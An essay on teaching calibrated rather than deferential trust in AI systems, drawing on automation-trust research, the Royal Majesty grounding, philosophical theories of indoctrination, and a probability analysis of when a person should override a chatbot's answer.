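# Teaching calibrated rather than deferential trust in AI systems

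## What trust in an AI system is, and how it can be wrong

Trust in an AI system is calibrated when it is high where the system is reliable, low where it is not, and changes as the reliability changes. The idea comes from human factors research, the study of how people work with machines, which applied it to autopilots and factory controllers long before anyone used a chatbot. A course on AI can teach this kind of trust, or it can teach people to accept what the system produces. The results can look alike while the system's advice is good, because people who accept the advice for good reasons behave the same way as people who accept everything.

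Suppose the editor of a television reference book asks a chatbot which American station first showed the Canadian reality series *To Serve and Protect*. The chatbot, which has no web search, names a station fluently and without hedging. The editor can print the answer, check it elsewhere, or reject it and leave the entry blank. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) use this question in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* as an example of a simple query about a rare fact, a kind of query that leading models without outside tools still answer confidently and wrongly. They argue that models have become more accurate on such questions mostly by storing more facts, and much less by getting better at distinguishing what they know from what they don't.

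A chatbot can avoid some errors by not answering when its confidence is low, but it will also withhold correct answers. Yona and colleagues simulated a model that errs on 25% of questions and whose confidence scores are right on average. To bring its errors down to 5%, the model had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. Few developers will accept that loss, so the editor still has to judge which answers to trust.

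How well an AI's answer reads is a poor guide to whether it is true. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people questions with a model's answers and explanations, but not its internal confidence, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Given the model's ordinary explanations, people tended to overestimate its accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. They judged better when the wording reflected the model's own confidence. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all old by now, so the size of the error may have changed.

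### Trust, reliance and deference

The standard account of trust in machines is the review *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004). It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, which can be a machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Both conditions hold for the editor, who does not know whether the answer is right and whose book will contain the error if it isn't.

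Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the output. Lee and See borrow a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Circumstances often don't allow it, as when an operator trusts a machine but has no time to engage it, or finds that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Conversely, an editor an hour from deadline may print an answer he half doubts.

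When Lee and See wrote, the most widely used definition of trust was from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman in 1995. It makes trust a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which is closer to an intention than an attitude. Lee and See object on practical grounds that if trust is an intention or a behaviour, its effects get mixed up with those of workload or self-confidence. This matters for anyone running a course, because they can't tell what learners will do with the system's next answer from an end-of-course questionnaire about trust, or what learners think of the system from the number of answers they accept.

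To defer is to adopt an answer because of its source, without weighing the reasons for it. An editor who believes what a chatbot says about a broadcast station because the chatbot is usually right about such things is deferring, and so is an editor who looks the station up in a broadcaster's archive and believes the archive. People defer to doctors and timetables every day and would manage badly otherwise, so deference is not a fault in itself. It becomes one when it no longer depends on how good the source is, so that the person would have believed a worse system just as readily.

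### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See describe several ways trust can match or fail to match a machine. The most familiar is calibration, the match between how much a person trusts the system and how capable it is. Overtrust exceeds the system's capability, and distrust falls short of it. Suppose the editor's chatbot, working without search, correctly answers 60% of questions about obscure programmes. An editor who expects it to be right about 60% of the time is well calibrated. One who expects 90% overtrusts it, and one who expects 20% distrusts it.

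Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose the publisher now connects the chatbot to a search engine and it gets 95 of the 100 questions right. If the editor's trust rises only from 60% to 65%, resolution is poor, because a large change in the system has produced a small change in trust. Good calibration on average can hide poor resolution. Yona and colleagues give the extreme case for a model's own confidence. A model that attaches 60% confidence to every answer, and is right 60% of the time, is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The same is true of a person's trust if they trust every answer at 60%.

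Functional specificity, one of two forms of specificity, is the degree to which trust attaches to particular functions and modes of a system instead of to the system as a whole. Trust in current chatbots needs to be highly specific in this sense, because no single level of trust suits everything they do. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) starts from the experience of getting a correct answer to one prompt and a plausible, confidently wrong answer to another that looks much like it. The model is competent in some areas and makes errors in others, and users cannot tell at first where the errors will be. The paper cites a field experiment in which AI improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that seemed similar.

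*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants used an AI tool less when they saw it make more errors. Whether the errors were on easy or hard tasks made no significant difference to how much they relied on it. People may keep a rough count of failures and pay less attention to where the failures happen. However, a null result can have other causes, and the location of the errors did affect how well participants expected the tool to perform.

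Temporal specificity is the degree to which trust follows changes in capability from one moment to the next. In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, complained about its quality. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three separate changes in the company's products. Willison (2026) noted that the underlying models were not the cause. One change, on March 26, was meant to clear the model's older reasoning once when a user came back to a session after more than an hour away. A bug repeated the clearing at every turn for the rest of the session, which made the tool forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic's own reviews missed the bug, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*, and the company fixed it on April 10. A later instruction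 to keep answers short lowered quality by about 3% on a broad set of tests before the company withdrew it on April 20. So a programmer who trusted the tool because of its work in February was trusting a somewhat different tool in April. While the bug lasted, the tool could also get worse within a single day, after a break of more than an hour.

Trust this fine-grained needs information, which Lee and See sort into three kinds. Performance is what the system has done so far, process is how it works, and purpose is what its designers built it for. Each kind can partly substitute for the others. For example, someone who knows that a chatbot without search has to answer from its training can guess that it will be weak on rare facts before seeing it fail on one. Trust that rests on a single kind tends to be fragile. It is unclear how much of this members of the public can be expected to learn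 about products that change every few weeks, and this limits what any course can promise.

### Misuse and disuse

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley gave the field its terms for the ways people use automation badly. Misuse is relying on automation too much, which leads people to monitor it poorly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation or using it too little. Abuse is automation of a job by designers or managers without due regard for how it affects the people who work with the machine.

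The usual example of misuse is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which left Bermuda for Boston at noon on June 9, 1995. About half an hour out, the navigator compared the ship's GPS position with the one from Loran-C, an independent system that uses radio stations on land, and the two agreed to within about a mile. Some twenty minutes later, the cable to the GPS antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which works out a position from course and speed, and the autopilot, which could not detect the switch, stopped correcting for wind and current. The timeline in the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), implies that the ship sailed like this for about 33 hours (Lee and See give 24).

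The officers had several chances to notice the error. On the second evening the chief officer took a radar echo for the buoy at the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes, because it appeared where the GPS position had led him to expect it. The echo probably came from a different buoy, which marked a shoal about 17 miles to the west. The second officer, on the next watch, did not see the next buoy but told the captain he had. He took no action when lookouts reported red lights and then blue and white water ahead. The ship ran aground near Nantucket, 17 miles from where the officers thought they were. Nobody was hurt, and the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

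The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997) lists the officers' overreliance on the automated bridge first among the probable causes, but it also cites the design of the equipment and the cruise line's failure to train its crew. The manufacturer offered classroom and simulator training, but the owner had not bought any. The second officer had learned the system by reading manuals, watching colleagues and using it under supervision in routine conditions, so he had probably had very little practice at recognising a malfunction. In Lee and See's terms, the crew's trust lacked both kinds of specificity. They trusted the GPS as a whole, with little or no knowledge of its dead-reckoning mode. It had earned their trust at half past twelve, but they kept trusting it after the cable failed. They had come to trust the system by using it daily while it worked, which taught them almost nothing about when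 to stop.

Lee and See's example of disuse is the paper mills that Shoshana Zuboff described in 1988, where some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost part of the benefit. *I wouldn’t bank on IT*, Woudhuysen's sceptical review of Zuboff's book, recounts what the book calls a "crisis of trust" among pulp-mill workers. People who used to walk the floor now sat at screens, unsure what the symbols meant or what pressing a button did. Woudhuysen finds Zuboff's evidence contradictory, and the case is less well documented than the shipwreck. This may be typical of disuse, since a missed benefit doesn't prompt an official inquiry the way an accident caused by misuse can.

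Disuse is often a response to experience too. Parasuraman and Riley say that false alarms commonly cause it, and that these happen because designers ignore how rare the danger is. If a fault occurs in one case out of 1,000, an alarm that goes off wrongly in 1% of normal cases will give about ten false alarms for every real one. Operators who learn to ignore it will be right most of the time but will miss real faults.

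### Four outcomes, and the problem for an overseer

When a system gives advice and a person either accepts or rejects it, there are four possible outcomes.

| | The person accepts the advice | The person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **The advice is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **The advice is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

Checking, the editor's remaining option, has no column because it leads to one of these same outcomes, though it takes time. A single outcome is also weak evidence about a person's trust. An editor who rightly expects a chatbot to be correct nine times in ten will still sometimes accept a wrong answer, and a careless editor will often accept a right one by luck. Over many decisions, the two editors differ in discernment, the ability to tell right advice from wrong, which is distinct from a general readiness to accept or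 reject advice.

Automation bias refers to errors people make by following a machine's wrong advice (errors of commission) or by missing something because the machine failed to flag it (errors of omission). The table leaves out errors of omission because they involve no advice to accept. The *Royal Majesty*'s officers made both kinds of error when they steered by a false position and did not look for a fault that the autopilot could not report. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes harms from such errors, ranging from false legal accusations to deaths.

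Complacency is checking a machine less than its reliability warrants, so light checking of a very reliable machine is not complacent. Complacency also differs from a trusting temperament. In a 1993 experiment that Lee and See cite, people who scored high on a questionnaire meant to measure complacency caught 53.4% of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant, while low scorers caught 18.7%. A course that only makes people more suspicious may therefore not address complacency.

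AI literacy covers the knowledge, skills and dispositions that people need to use AI systems, judge them and, where appropriate, refuse them. Human oversight means arrangements under which people can understand, question, correct or stop an AI system, and in some settings the law requires it. Oversight depends on literacy because an overseer is useful only if the recommendations they reject are mostly wrong ones. If a system gives 100 recommendations and 90 are right, an overseer who accepts them all lets through ten errors, the same result as having no overseer. An overseer who rejects them all stops the ten errors but also discards the 90 good recommendations, so the organisation gains nothing from having the system.

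Anyone who wants to teach that ability must first choose an aim, which includes deciding where teaching becomes indoctrination and when it is reasonable to defer to a machine. They must then choose a way to measure whether learners have reached that aim, teach them, and finally evaluate the programme. The sections below follow that order.

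## What separates teaching from indoctrination

A publisher worried about its editors' use of chatbots could tell them never to trust one, and could make it embarrassing to disagree. Fewer wrong answers would get into print, but most people would still feel that something was wrong with the teaching. They would feel the same about a course that left the editors accepting whatever the chatbot produced. The usual name for this fault is indoctrination. *Indoctrination, Moral Instruction, and Nonrational Beliefs* (Merry, 2005) reports that before the 1920s many people saw education and indoctrination as the same thing. *Does indoctrination still matter?* (Hand, 2025) describes a broad consensus, going back at least fifty years, that indoctrination is a vice of teaching. Philosophers still disagree about what the vice consists in. Some locate it in the teacher's intentions, some in the lesson's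 content, some in the teaching method, and others in the state of mind the teaching produces.

### Intention, content, method and outcome

The moral philosopher R. M. Hare distinguished teaching from indoctrination by the teacher's purpose. Teachers educate if they want pupils to think for themselves eventually, and indoctrinate if they want them not to. This definition sensibly excludes parents who tell a three-year-old not to hit people without giving a reason, since they usually hope the child will think about it later. In Ivan Snook's version, people indoctrinate when they teach something intending pupils to believe it whatever the evidence. *An Epistemological Account of Indoctrination* (Raimondi, 2021) describes Snook's version and its rivals.

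But a teacher's intention may not match the result. *Another Look At Indoctrination* (Casement, 1983) describes a teacher who presents three views of stealing and wants the class to choose between them. The teacher's own opinion shows through anyway, and some pupils adopt it out of awe, just as they might have if the teacher had set out to indoctrinate them. Another teacher may try to indoctrinate a class that isn't listening, and fail. John White, who defended the intention theory, feared that if accidents count, anyone acting on any intention might be indoctrinating someone, and the word would mean nothing. Casement answers that we need a name for the accidental cases too, and that it makes sense to speak of intentional and unintentional indoctrination. John Wilson defended the theory differently, arguing that teachers may not know what they are really aiming at. Raimondi objects that nobody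 could then tell indoctrination from education, which seems right.

Wilson had earlier emphasized content. In that account, to indoctrinate is to teach as certain something that a sane and sensible person could doubt while knowing all the relevant facts. Antony Flew described indoctrination as teaching doctrines that are false or that nobody knows to be true, and Ranalli, in *Indoctrination*, discusses a popular version on which the content has to be an ideology. Content theories explain why nobody worries about indoctrinating children with French grammar. They have trouble with Beddor's (2023) example of a Darwinist re-education camp whose inmates come out believing in evolution dogmatically. The camp indoctrinates people even though the evidence for evolution is excellent. Wilson's and Flew's versions are also too broad. Merry points out that ordinary beliefs about interest rates or gun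 laws go beyond the evidence, yet picking them up isn't indoctrination.

According to the method theory, teachers indoctrinate when they get pupils to believe something without letting them assess the reasons for it. But children learn the multiplication tables by drill, and hardly anyone objects. Eamonn Callan and Dylan Arena, whose 2009 handbook chapter Ranalli quotes, raise the more damaging objection that the most flagrant indoctrinators argue constantly. They teach the standard arguments for a creed and rebuttals to each heresy, so their pupils may out-argue a doubter without ever taking the doubt seriously.

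The outcome theory avoids these problems by defining indoctrination by its effect on the learner. In Ranalli's summary, teaching is indoctrination when it produces dogmatism, the habit of ignoring or dismissing relevant challenges to what one believes. But a child who learns that the Earth is round and dismisses flat-earth claims without a hearing is dogmatic, and nothing seems to have gone wrong. *Being Open-minded about Open-mindedness* collects other cases in which philosophers think a closed mind is appropriate, such as when responding to wartime propaganda or the arguments of racists. One can reply that these challenges aren't relevant, but then someone has to decide which ones are. Merry adds that it is hard to be certain that anybody has lost the ability to change their mind, since even thoroughly brainwashed people sometimes do.

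The outcome theory still holds up best. Dahlbeck (2021), in *Spinoza on the teaching of doctrines*, adopts it because no intention, content or method guarantees a closed mind. It also suits anyone responsible for an AI course, because they can examine what learners do afterwards much more easily than what a trainer intended.

### A closed mind or a disregard for evidence

Outcome theorists disagree about which outcome matters. For Callan and Arena it is closed-mindedness. A person believes something with a closed mind, on their definition, if an excessive emotional attachment to the belief's being true makes them unable or unwilling to give due regard to reasons for a contrary belief. The belief has become part of the person's identity, so evidence against it feels like a threat. For example, an illustrator whose reputation rests on refusing AI tools might dismiss every report that they have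 improved.

Harvey Siegel had proposed a broader criterion in *Educating Reason* (1988). He defines indoctrination there as teaching that fosters a "non-evidential" style of belief, in which a person is not disposed to seek reasons and base beliefs on them. This can result from attachment or any other cause. In *Open-mindedness, Critical Thinking, and Indoctrination* (2009), Siegel argues that Callan and Arena's account depends on his, because their closed mind is one that disregards evidence for a particular reason. They preferred closed-mindedness mainly because it comes in degrees, as indoctrination does, whereas they took disregard for evidence to be all or nothing. Siegel replies that disregard for evidence also comes in degrees.

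The dispute bears on AI because of a point Callan and Arena make in a note. They write that credulity and intellectual sloth can also keep people from inquiring, but that these are different faults from a closed mind, so teaching that produces them isn't indoctrination. Siegel thinks this assumes what they need to prove. Office staff, for example, might come away from a course accepting a chatbot's answers because checking is tedious and the trainer made it sound unnecessary. They have no emotional stake in the chatbot and would cheerfully reconsider an answer if a colleague asked. Siegel would say the course has indoctrinated them, while Callan and Arena would say it has harmed them in some other way.

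Siegel's main argument comes from William Hare's work on open-mindedness. William Hare defines it as being willing and able to revise one's views in the light of evidence and argument, which doesn't require reasoning well. For example, someone might reason that a chatbot would give an exact date if it had looked the date up, so a chatbot that gives an exact date must have looked it up. This is a fallacy, because the chatbot could have made the date up. By William Hare's standard, the person is still open-minded if they drop the argument once somebody points out the flaw. Critical thinking requires this willingness and also skill in weighing reasons. Siegel concludes that critical thinking is the more fundamental aim of education, and that a failure of it is therefore the better mark of indoctrination. William Hare later told him that open-mindedness does require some minimal competence, but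 Siegel thinks his argument still holds.

Siegel admits to "conflicting intuitions" about credulous students and says his case rests on giving education a more unified theory. That isn't enough to settle the matter. The gap may be narrower than it looks, because Cardiff University's *What is Closed-Mindedness?* suggests that a person can be closed-minded in the way she starts an inquiry, before she has any belief to be attached to. That would cover at least some of the office staff.

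*How to Make Our Ideas of Indoctrination Clear* (Bredo, 2009) recommends asking what each definition is good for instead of which is correct. Callan and Arena's is good for choosing a remedy, since a person whose identity is at stake needs different help from one who can't be bothered. But a trainer who looked only for closed minds would overlook the office staff, and easy acceptance is probably a more common result of AI courses than passionate attachment. Siegel's definition is therefore more useful for judging a course. It doesn't count all deference as indoctrination, because someone who defers to a system because of its record is relying on a kind of evidence.

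### Four lessons about AI

The table applies the theories to four lessons that a course might include. The outcome theory has two columns because of the dispute above.

| Lesson | Intention | Content | Method | Closed mind (Callan and Arena) | Disregard for evidence (Siegel) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The AI is reliable, use it" | Only if the teacher wants to stop doubts | Yes for Wilson, if the claim is uncertain; no if only ideologies count | Yes, if the teacher gives no evidence | Seldom | Yes, if learners stop noticing results |
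| "Never trust AI" | Only if the teacher wants to stop doubts | Yes for Wilson; closer to an ideology | Yes, if the teacher gives no evidence | Yes, if refusal becomes part of an identity | Yes, if good results no longer count |
| A company's account of its own product | Depends on the company, perhaps not on the trainer | No, if every claim is true and well supported | Yes, if it hides the failures | Seldom | Yes, if learners look for no other evidence |
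| Drilled checking habits | No, if the aim is independent judgement | No | Yes, if the drill comes without reasons | Seldom | Only if checking becomes a ritual |

A teacher can say that an AI system is reliable without indoctrinating anyone. If a chatbot has answered 95 of 100 questions correctly, and the teacher explains what the questions were, learners have evidence and know roughly what it covers. A teacher who calls the system reliable without giving evidence, or extends the claim to "AI" in general, presents an uncertain claim as certain. Adding that only people who are afraid of technology have doubts makes this worse. Ranalli's *Closed-minded Belief and Indoctrination* (2022) calls such additions "epistemically insulating content", meaning content that makes it wrong, morally or intellectually, even to consider the alternatives seriously. On that account, this content causes the learner's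 closed-mindedness.

"Never trust AI" can be insulated in the same way, for example by the remark that only cheats use chatbots. The lesson is easy to mistake for critical thinking because those who follow it look careful, but they need no more discernment than an overseer who rejects every recommendation. It is also the most likely of the four lessons to produce a closed mind in Callan and Arena's sense, because refusing AI can become a matter of professional pride or moral principle, while using a chatbot for summaries rarely does.

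A company's account of its product may contain no false sentences, so any fault would lie in what it leaves out. Even a section answering common criticisms doesn't guarantee openness, given what Callan and Arena observed about indoctrinators and their rebuttals. It is also unclear whose intention would count, since the trainer may sincerely believe the material. Rebecca Taylor, in *Indoctrination and Social Context* (2017), treats indoctrination as the work of a whole system in which people with authority produce or reinforce closed-mindedness, so the classroom teacher shares the responsibility. White replied in the same year, in a paper that Dahlbeck discusses, that those who run the system are the indoctrinators and that the teacher can be as much a victim as the students. Either way, an inspector who only watched the trainer would miss part of the problem, particularly where the company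 also pays for the course.

Drilling habits is a borderline case of indoctrination. Most of these philosophers apply the word only to teaching beliefs, so drilling learners to open a second source before using a chatbot's answer strictly falls outside it. But the drill also teaches the belief that the second source is worth consulting. R. F. Atkinson distinguished trained people, who know why they proceed as they do, from drilled people, who can only apply a rule of thumb. A drilled learner might check every answer against a website that republishes chatbot text. A teacher can explain in a minute that the second source has to be independent of the chatbot, and this answers most of the objection that the drill is indoctrination.

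### Whether an AI tutor can indoctrinate

Philosophers disagree about whether a chatbot has intentions. If it has none, it cannot indoctrinate according to the intention theory, though its developers or the school might indoctrinate through it. The content, method and outcome theories apply whether or not the chatbot has intentions. Casement ultimately judges indoctrination by what happens to the learner, but also requires a teacher who means to affect the learner somehow, even if only to educate. A tutor without intentions would not meet that requirement on its own.

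Indoctrination's effect on the learner can occur even when nobody intends it. Wineburg and Ziv (2025) write that a chatbot's display of certainty sways many people. They cite OpenAI researchers who traced confident errors partly to training in which "I don't know" scores no better than a wrong answer.

Gideon Yaffe, whose work on manipulation Raimondi builds on, imagines two people who give money to the cult leader David Koresh. One does so because indoctrination has convinced her that he is the messiah, the other because her tea leaves say he is trustworthy. For the moment, they respond to reasons in the same way. But Koresh watches the first and corrects her whenever she wavers, while nothing stops the second from losing faith in tea leaves. A textbook full of errors is like the tea leaves because it can't respond when a reader starts to doubt it. A tutor that answers each doubt with fresh,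 fluent reassurance reinforces the belief as Koresh does, whether or not anyone wants it preserved.

An AI tutor may also make a student more open-minded. Western University's *AI and the Pedagogical Relationship* raises concerns about the "empty space" behind a model's output, but it also says that a student too embarrassed to raise a taboo idea with a teacher may do better with an AI tutor than on the message board where people usually discuss it. So it makes little sense to judge whether AI tutors as a class teach or indoctrinate. A school can instead ask whether students who use a particular tutor become harder to correct.

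### The paradox of indoctrination

All of this assumes that teachers can avoid indoctrinating, but there is a well-known argument that they can't. Education is meant to produce people who hold their beliefs for good reasons. To tell good reasons from bad, a pupil needs standards, and a beginner has none by which to judge the first ones taught. The pupil must therefore accept those without reasons, which looks like indoctrination. Ranalli calls this the paradox of indoctrination and refers to a 1983 paper by C. J. B. Macmillan. A small version of it arises in AI courses, where a learner who doesn't yet see why a model's confident tone is poor evidence has to take the teacher's word for it before being able to test it.

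Some philosophers accept that indoctrination is unavoidable. Lopez (2012) holds that institutional education is inherently indoctrinative. Dahlbeck, drawing on Spinoza, argues that human reason is too weak to manage without shared emotional support, and that some indoctrination can therefore do good. Henry Rosemont advised keeping indoctrination to a minimum and choosing the materials likely to do the least harm. Hand rejects the view that indoctrination is unavoidable, as well as the views that it is impossible and that it is desirable.

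Merry replies that calling all such teaching indoctrination makes the word trivial. Young children can't yet follow moral reasons, so parents teach them honesty by example and instruction. Merry draws on George Sher and William Bennett, who argued in 1982 that this need not damage a child's later independence. A parent can use nonrational means to instil the desire to act on good reasons, and an adult with that desire can examine everything else, including the upbringing that produced it. Teachers also don't have to present every side. A school may teach that racism is wrong without inviting children to see the world as a racist does, because anyone can examine the reasons later. For Merry, indoctrination depends on how people come to hold their beliefs, and moral instruction is defensible if it leaves their commitments at least slightly open to revision.

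Merry also warns that the early training Sher and Bennett describe, which clears away motives that compete with morality, might clear away reasons the child will need. This seems the right worry to have about AI courses too. Learners who follow the rule "Always look for a second source" can find out that it is sometimes unnecessary, whereas "Never trust AI" discourages the trials that could correct it. Merry's defence is also strongest for small children. Adults on a workplace course can follow an explanation, so a trainer can't justify withholding one by saying they weren't ready.

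### What the charge leaves out

Sonia Maria Pavel doubts that looking for a dividing line is worthwhile. In *The Limits of “Indoctrination” Talk*, published on the American Philosophical Association's blog in January 2026, Pavel argues that any definition of indoctrination will also cover processes that can't be removed from education, such as learning a first language or being impressed by Socrates at eighteen. An Idaho school reprimanded a teacher for a sign that read "Everyone is welcome here", but bare walls would also have shaped the pupils. Pavel also objects that accusations of indoctrination let people avoid saying what schools should teach. Those who make them rarely defend an alternative, and those who answer them say only that they teach students to think for themselves.

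The American Mind's *Parental Rights in the Age of AI Education*, from the American right, warns that AI in schools could indoctrinate children. Truthout's *Educational AI Risks Becoming an Authoritarian Vehicle for Thought Control* makes a similar charge from the left. A reader could accept both warnings and still not know what an AI tutor should teach.

Pavel's first argument has less force here than in a civics class. Second-graders can't say what evidence would count against their attachment to a flag, but people can measure a chatbot's error rate on tax questions, and learners can adjust their trust to match. The second argument applies in full. A designer could build a course from a chatbot's ten worst failures or its ten best successes and say that either one teaches critical thinking, but the two courses would leave students with very different levels of trust. The course designer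 has to choose the examples and defend the choice.

### A test for any lesson

Without settling the dispute, a teacher can test for indoctrination by asking whether learners can later revise the trust they were taught, and on what evidence. The first part of the question identifies the closed-mindedness that concerns Callan and Arena. The second part is needed because someone who changes their mind whenever a chatbot insists is also willing to revise. Tucker warns in *Open-mindedness* that students may lack the other traits of intellectual character they need to avoid the pitfalls of being open-minded.

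Teachers can test whether a course taught or indoctrinated by seeing how learners' trust responds to new material. Asking learners whether they think critically won't settle this, since refusing to hold any belief uncritically is, as Witmer (2023) remarks, easier said than done. After a course that recommends an AI tool for reading contracts, the teacher might show the class a record of a new version doing badly on leases. Trust should fall for leases and stay about the same for other contracts. After a course of warnings, a good record on some task should raise trust in the tool for that task. The teacher can then show an answer twice, the second time at greater length and in a more confident tone but with no new support. Trust should not change, although Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident.

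The test doesn't require learners to take every fringe claim seriously. A person can be sure that the Earth is round and still say what evidence would count against it. A learner who fails the test hasn't always been indoctrinated by the teacher. Raimondi argues that the pattern of reasoning found in indoctrinated people can also arise spontaneously, for instance in echo chambers. Some learners will also arrive with their minds made up about AI. The teacher therefore needs to give learners the same exercises before the course begins. If they respond to the evidence before the course but ignore it afterwards, the course is a likely cause.

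## When deferring to an AI is reasonable

A learner whose trust follows the evidence may still accept nearly everything a chatbot says. Suppose the editor's chatbot, now connected to a search engine, is right on 95% of broadcasting questions, while the editor, working from memory, is right on 70%. An editor who trusted the chatbot in line with those figures would side with it in almost every disagreement. A course in calibrated trust would then produce much the same behaviour as a course in obedience, and the publisher might ask why it should pay for the more difficult one.

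As the publisher suggests, deferring to a chatbot is reasonable for many questions, and philosophers worked out why long before chatbots existed. Deference and calibrated trust lead to different decisions when the chatbot is less reliable than usual, when the editor has relevant information the chatbot lacks, or when accuracy can't settle the question.

### Depending on experts

Most people believe that smoking causes lung cancer without having the evidence themselves. Hardwig (1985) argues in *Epistemic Dependence* that a layperson can still have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons for such a belief. Someone who worked everything out alone would have cruder and less reliable beliefs, so rationality sometimes "consists in refusing to think for oneself". In Hardwig's view, patients shouldn't diagnose themselves, even after reading up on the illness. They may raise an objection,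 but only someone with the doctor's training can judge it, so patients may have to accept that their objection fails even though it still seems good to them.

Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in it. Building the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps another 50.

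Hardwig allows some grounds for refusing to defer to an expert, who may have a stake in the outcome, be lying, or be covering for colleagues. Such suspicions matter more to laypeople than to other experts, who can test the argument itself. When the best experts disagree, a layperson should suspend judgement if possible.

Chatbots may not meet a further condition, Hardwig's requirement that a chain of appeals to authority end with someone who has the evidence. A cardiologist meets it by having examined the patient or read the trials. A chatbot that names a television station from memory may have no evidence for its answer, and the wording will look the same either way. If it links to a broadcaster's archive, the editor can check the evidence there. Otherwise the editor can rely only on the chatbot's track record.

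Scholars disagree about whether a good record makes an AI system an expert. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) denies that even a highly accurate system can have genuine expertise, or that its accuracy could oblige people to rely on it. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply to a similar critic that the comparison with experts was only meant to show that AI can be a source of authority and trust. That seems to be enough for the editor's purposes, since people believe thermometers without thinking of them as experts.

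### Letting an authority's view replace one's own

Hardwig leaves open what people should do with the opinion they already had. According to Baril's review of *Epistemic Authority*, Linda Zagzebski answers that the authority's belief should replace a person's other reasons, not be added to them. Philosophers call this preemption. The person still has the older reasons but stops weighing them, much as a driver at a red light doesn't weigh the law against being late. For Zagzebski, preemption is justified when a person conscientiously judges that believing the authority will serve them better than working the matter out alone. Even thermometers and GPS receivers can be authorities in this sense.

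The main argument for preemption comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, whom Lackey quotes at length in *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (2018). If someone always makes up their own mind first and then gives the authority's view some extra weight, their own view will still sometimes win. In those cases they go on making mistakes at their old rate, which is higher than the authority's. If they have no other relevant information, they can match the authority only by following it every time. Zagzebski adds an experiment in which a green light flashes 75% of the time and a red one the rest. Rats learn to always predict green and are right 75% of the time, while people predict green on about 75% of trials and are right only 62.5% of the time.

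Lackey thinks preemption leaves people defenceless against a bad authority. Someone raised among white supremacists may conscientiously judge that the group's teachings will survive reflection, because the group supplied the beliefs that person reflects with. Zagzebski replies that an outrageous claim can make an authority lose its standing. If a doctor prescribes 4,000 pills an hour, patients trust their own judgment about the pills more than the doctor's. Lackey asks how the claim could seem outrageous if the patients' other evidence no longer counts. The chief officer of the *Royal Majesty* had this problem when he used the GPS position to interpret the radar echo, which might have shown him that the position was wrong.

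A user who follows preemption also can't weigh two authorities against each other when they disagree. And people who later reject their authority may have gathered no evidence of their own. (A later section covers loss of skill, a related danger.)

Lackey then objects that Raz's argument doesn't show that other reasons should stop counting. A person who weighed the authority's word so heavily that it always won would score just as well as one who preempted, and a person who followed the authority except when certain that it was wrong could score even better. Lackey would therefore treat experts as advisers, the way a jury treats expert witnesses.

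Lackey is right that exceptions can improve on blind obedience, because people often have further information that Raz assumes they lack. But people can feel certain and still be wrong, so exceptions help only if people are right often enough when they make them. Simple arithmetic gives the required rate.

### When to override

Take a question with two possible answers, equally likely at the outset. The AI is right with probability *a* and the person with probability *p*, and their errors are independent. They disagree when exactly one of them is right. The person alone is right with probability *p*(1 − *a*), and the AI alone with probability *a*(1 − *p*). So in a disagreement the probability that the person is right is

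*p*(1 − *a*) / [*p*(1 − *a*) + *a*(1 − *p*)].

With *a* = 0.95 and *p* = 0.70, the editor and the chatbot will disagree on 320 questions in 1,000. The editor will be right on 35 of these, or 11%, and the chatbot on the other 285. On programmes the editor once worked on, *p* might be 0.97, and the editor would then be right in 63% of disagreements. The editor is right in more than half of disagreements exactly when *p* exceeds *a*. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, overriding the chatbot makes sense only in that case.

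Both accuracy rates have to be for the kind of question being asked. An editor who is right 70% of the time about obscure programmes should still overrule a chatbot that is right 60% of the time about them, and will be right in 61% of their disagreements. When there are more than two possible answers, both can be wrong even when they disagree, which is a reason to look the matter up.

Overriding a very accurate system can lose far more correct answers than it gains. If the chatbot is right on 95 of 100 questions, trusting the editor instead yields two more correct answers when the editor is right on 97, but fifteen fewer when the editor feels 97% sure and is right on only 80. If the chatbot is right on 60 and the editor on 70, trusting the editor yields ten more. Learners therefore have more to gain from finding out where a system is weak than from growing confident in their own strengths.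 Lackey's exception for certainty is a good rule for people who have tested their certainty, for instance by recording who turned out to be right in past disagreements.

Errors often aren't independent. The editor may have learned about a programme from the same mistaken web page that the chatbot found. When there are two possible answers, shared errors don't change the threshold, because each one removes one case where only the person is right and one where only the AI is right. But they do make agreement less reassuring. If errors are independent, the editor and the chatbot agree on 680 questions in 1,000 and are right on 98% of those. If they are both wrong on 40 questions instead of 15, and each has the same overall accuracy as before, they agree on 730 and are right on 94.5% of those, which is slightly worse than the chatbot alone. In that case, when they disagree, the editor is right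 less than 4% of the time.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, uses probability theory to show that a blind follower's agreement adds no evidence to a guru's testimony, however reliable the guru is. A second opinion supports the first only if the second person is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong. Asking another chatbot is therefore a weak check if the two learned from much the same text, and asking the same chatbot again may be weaker still.

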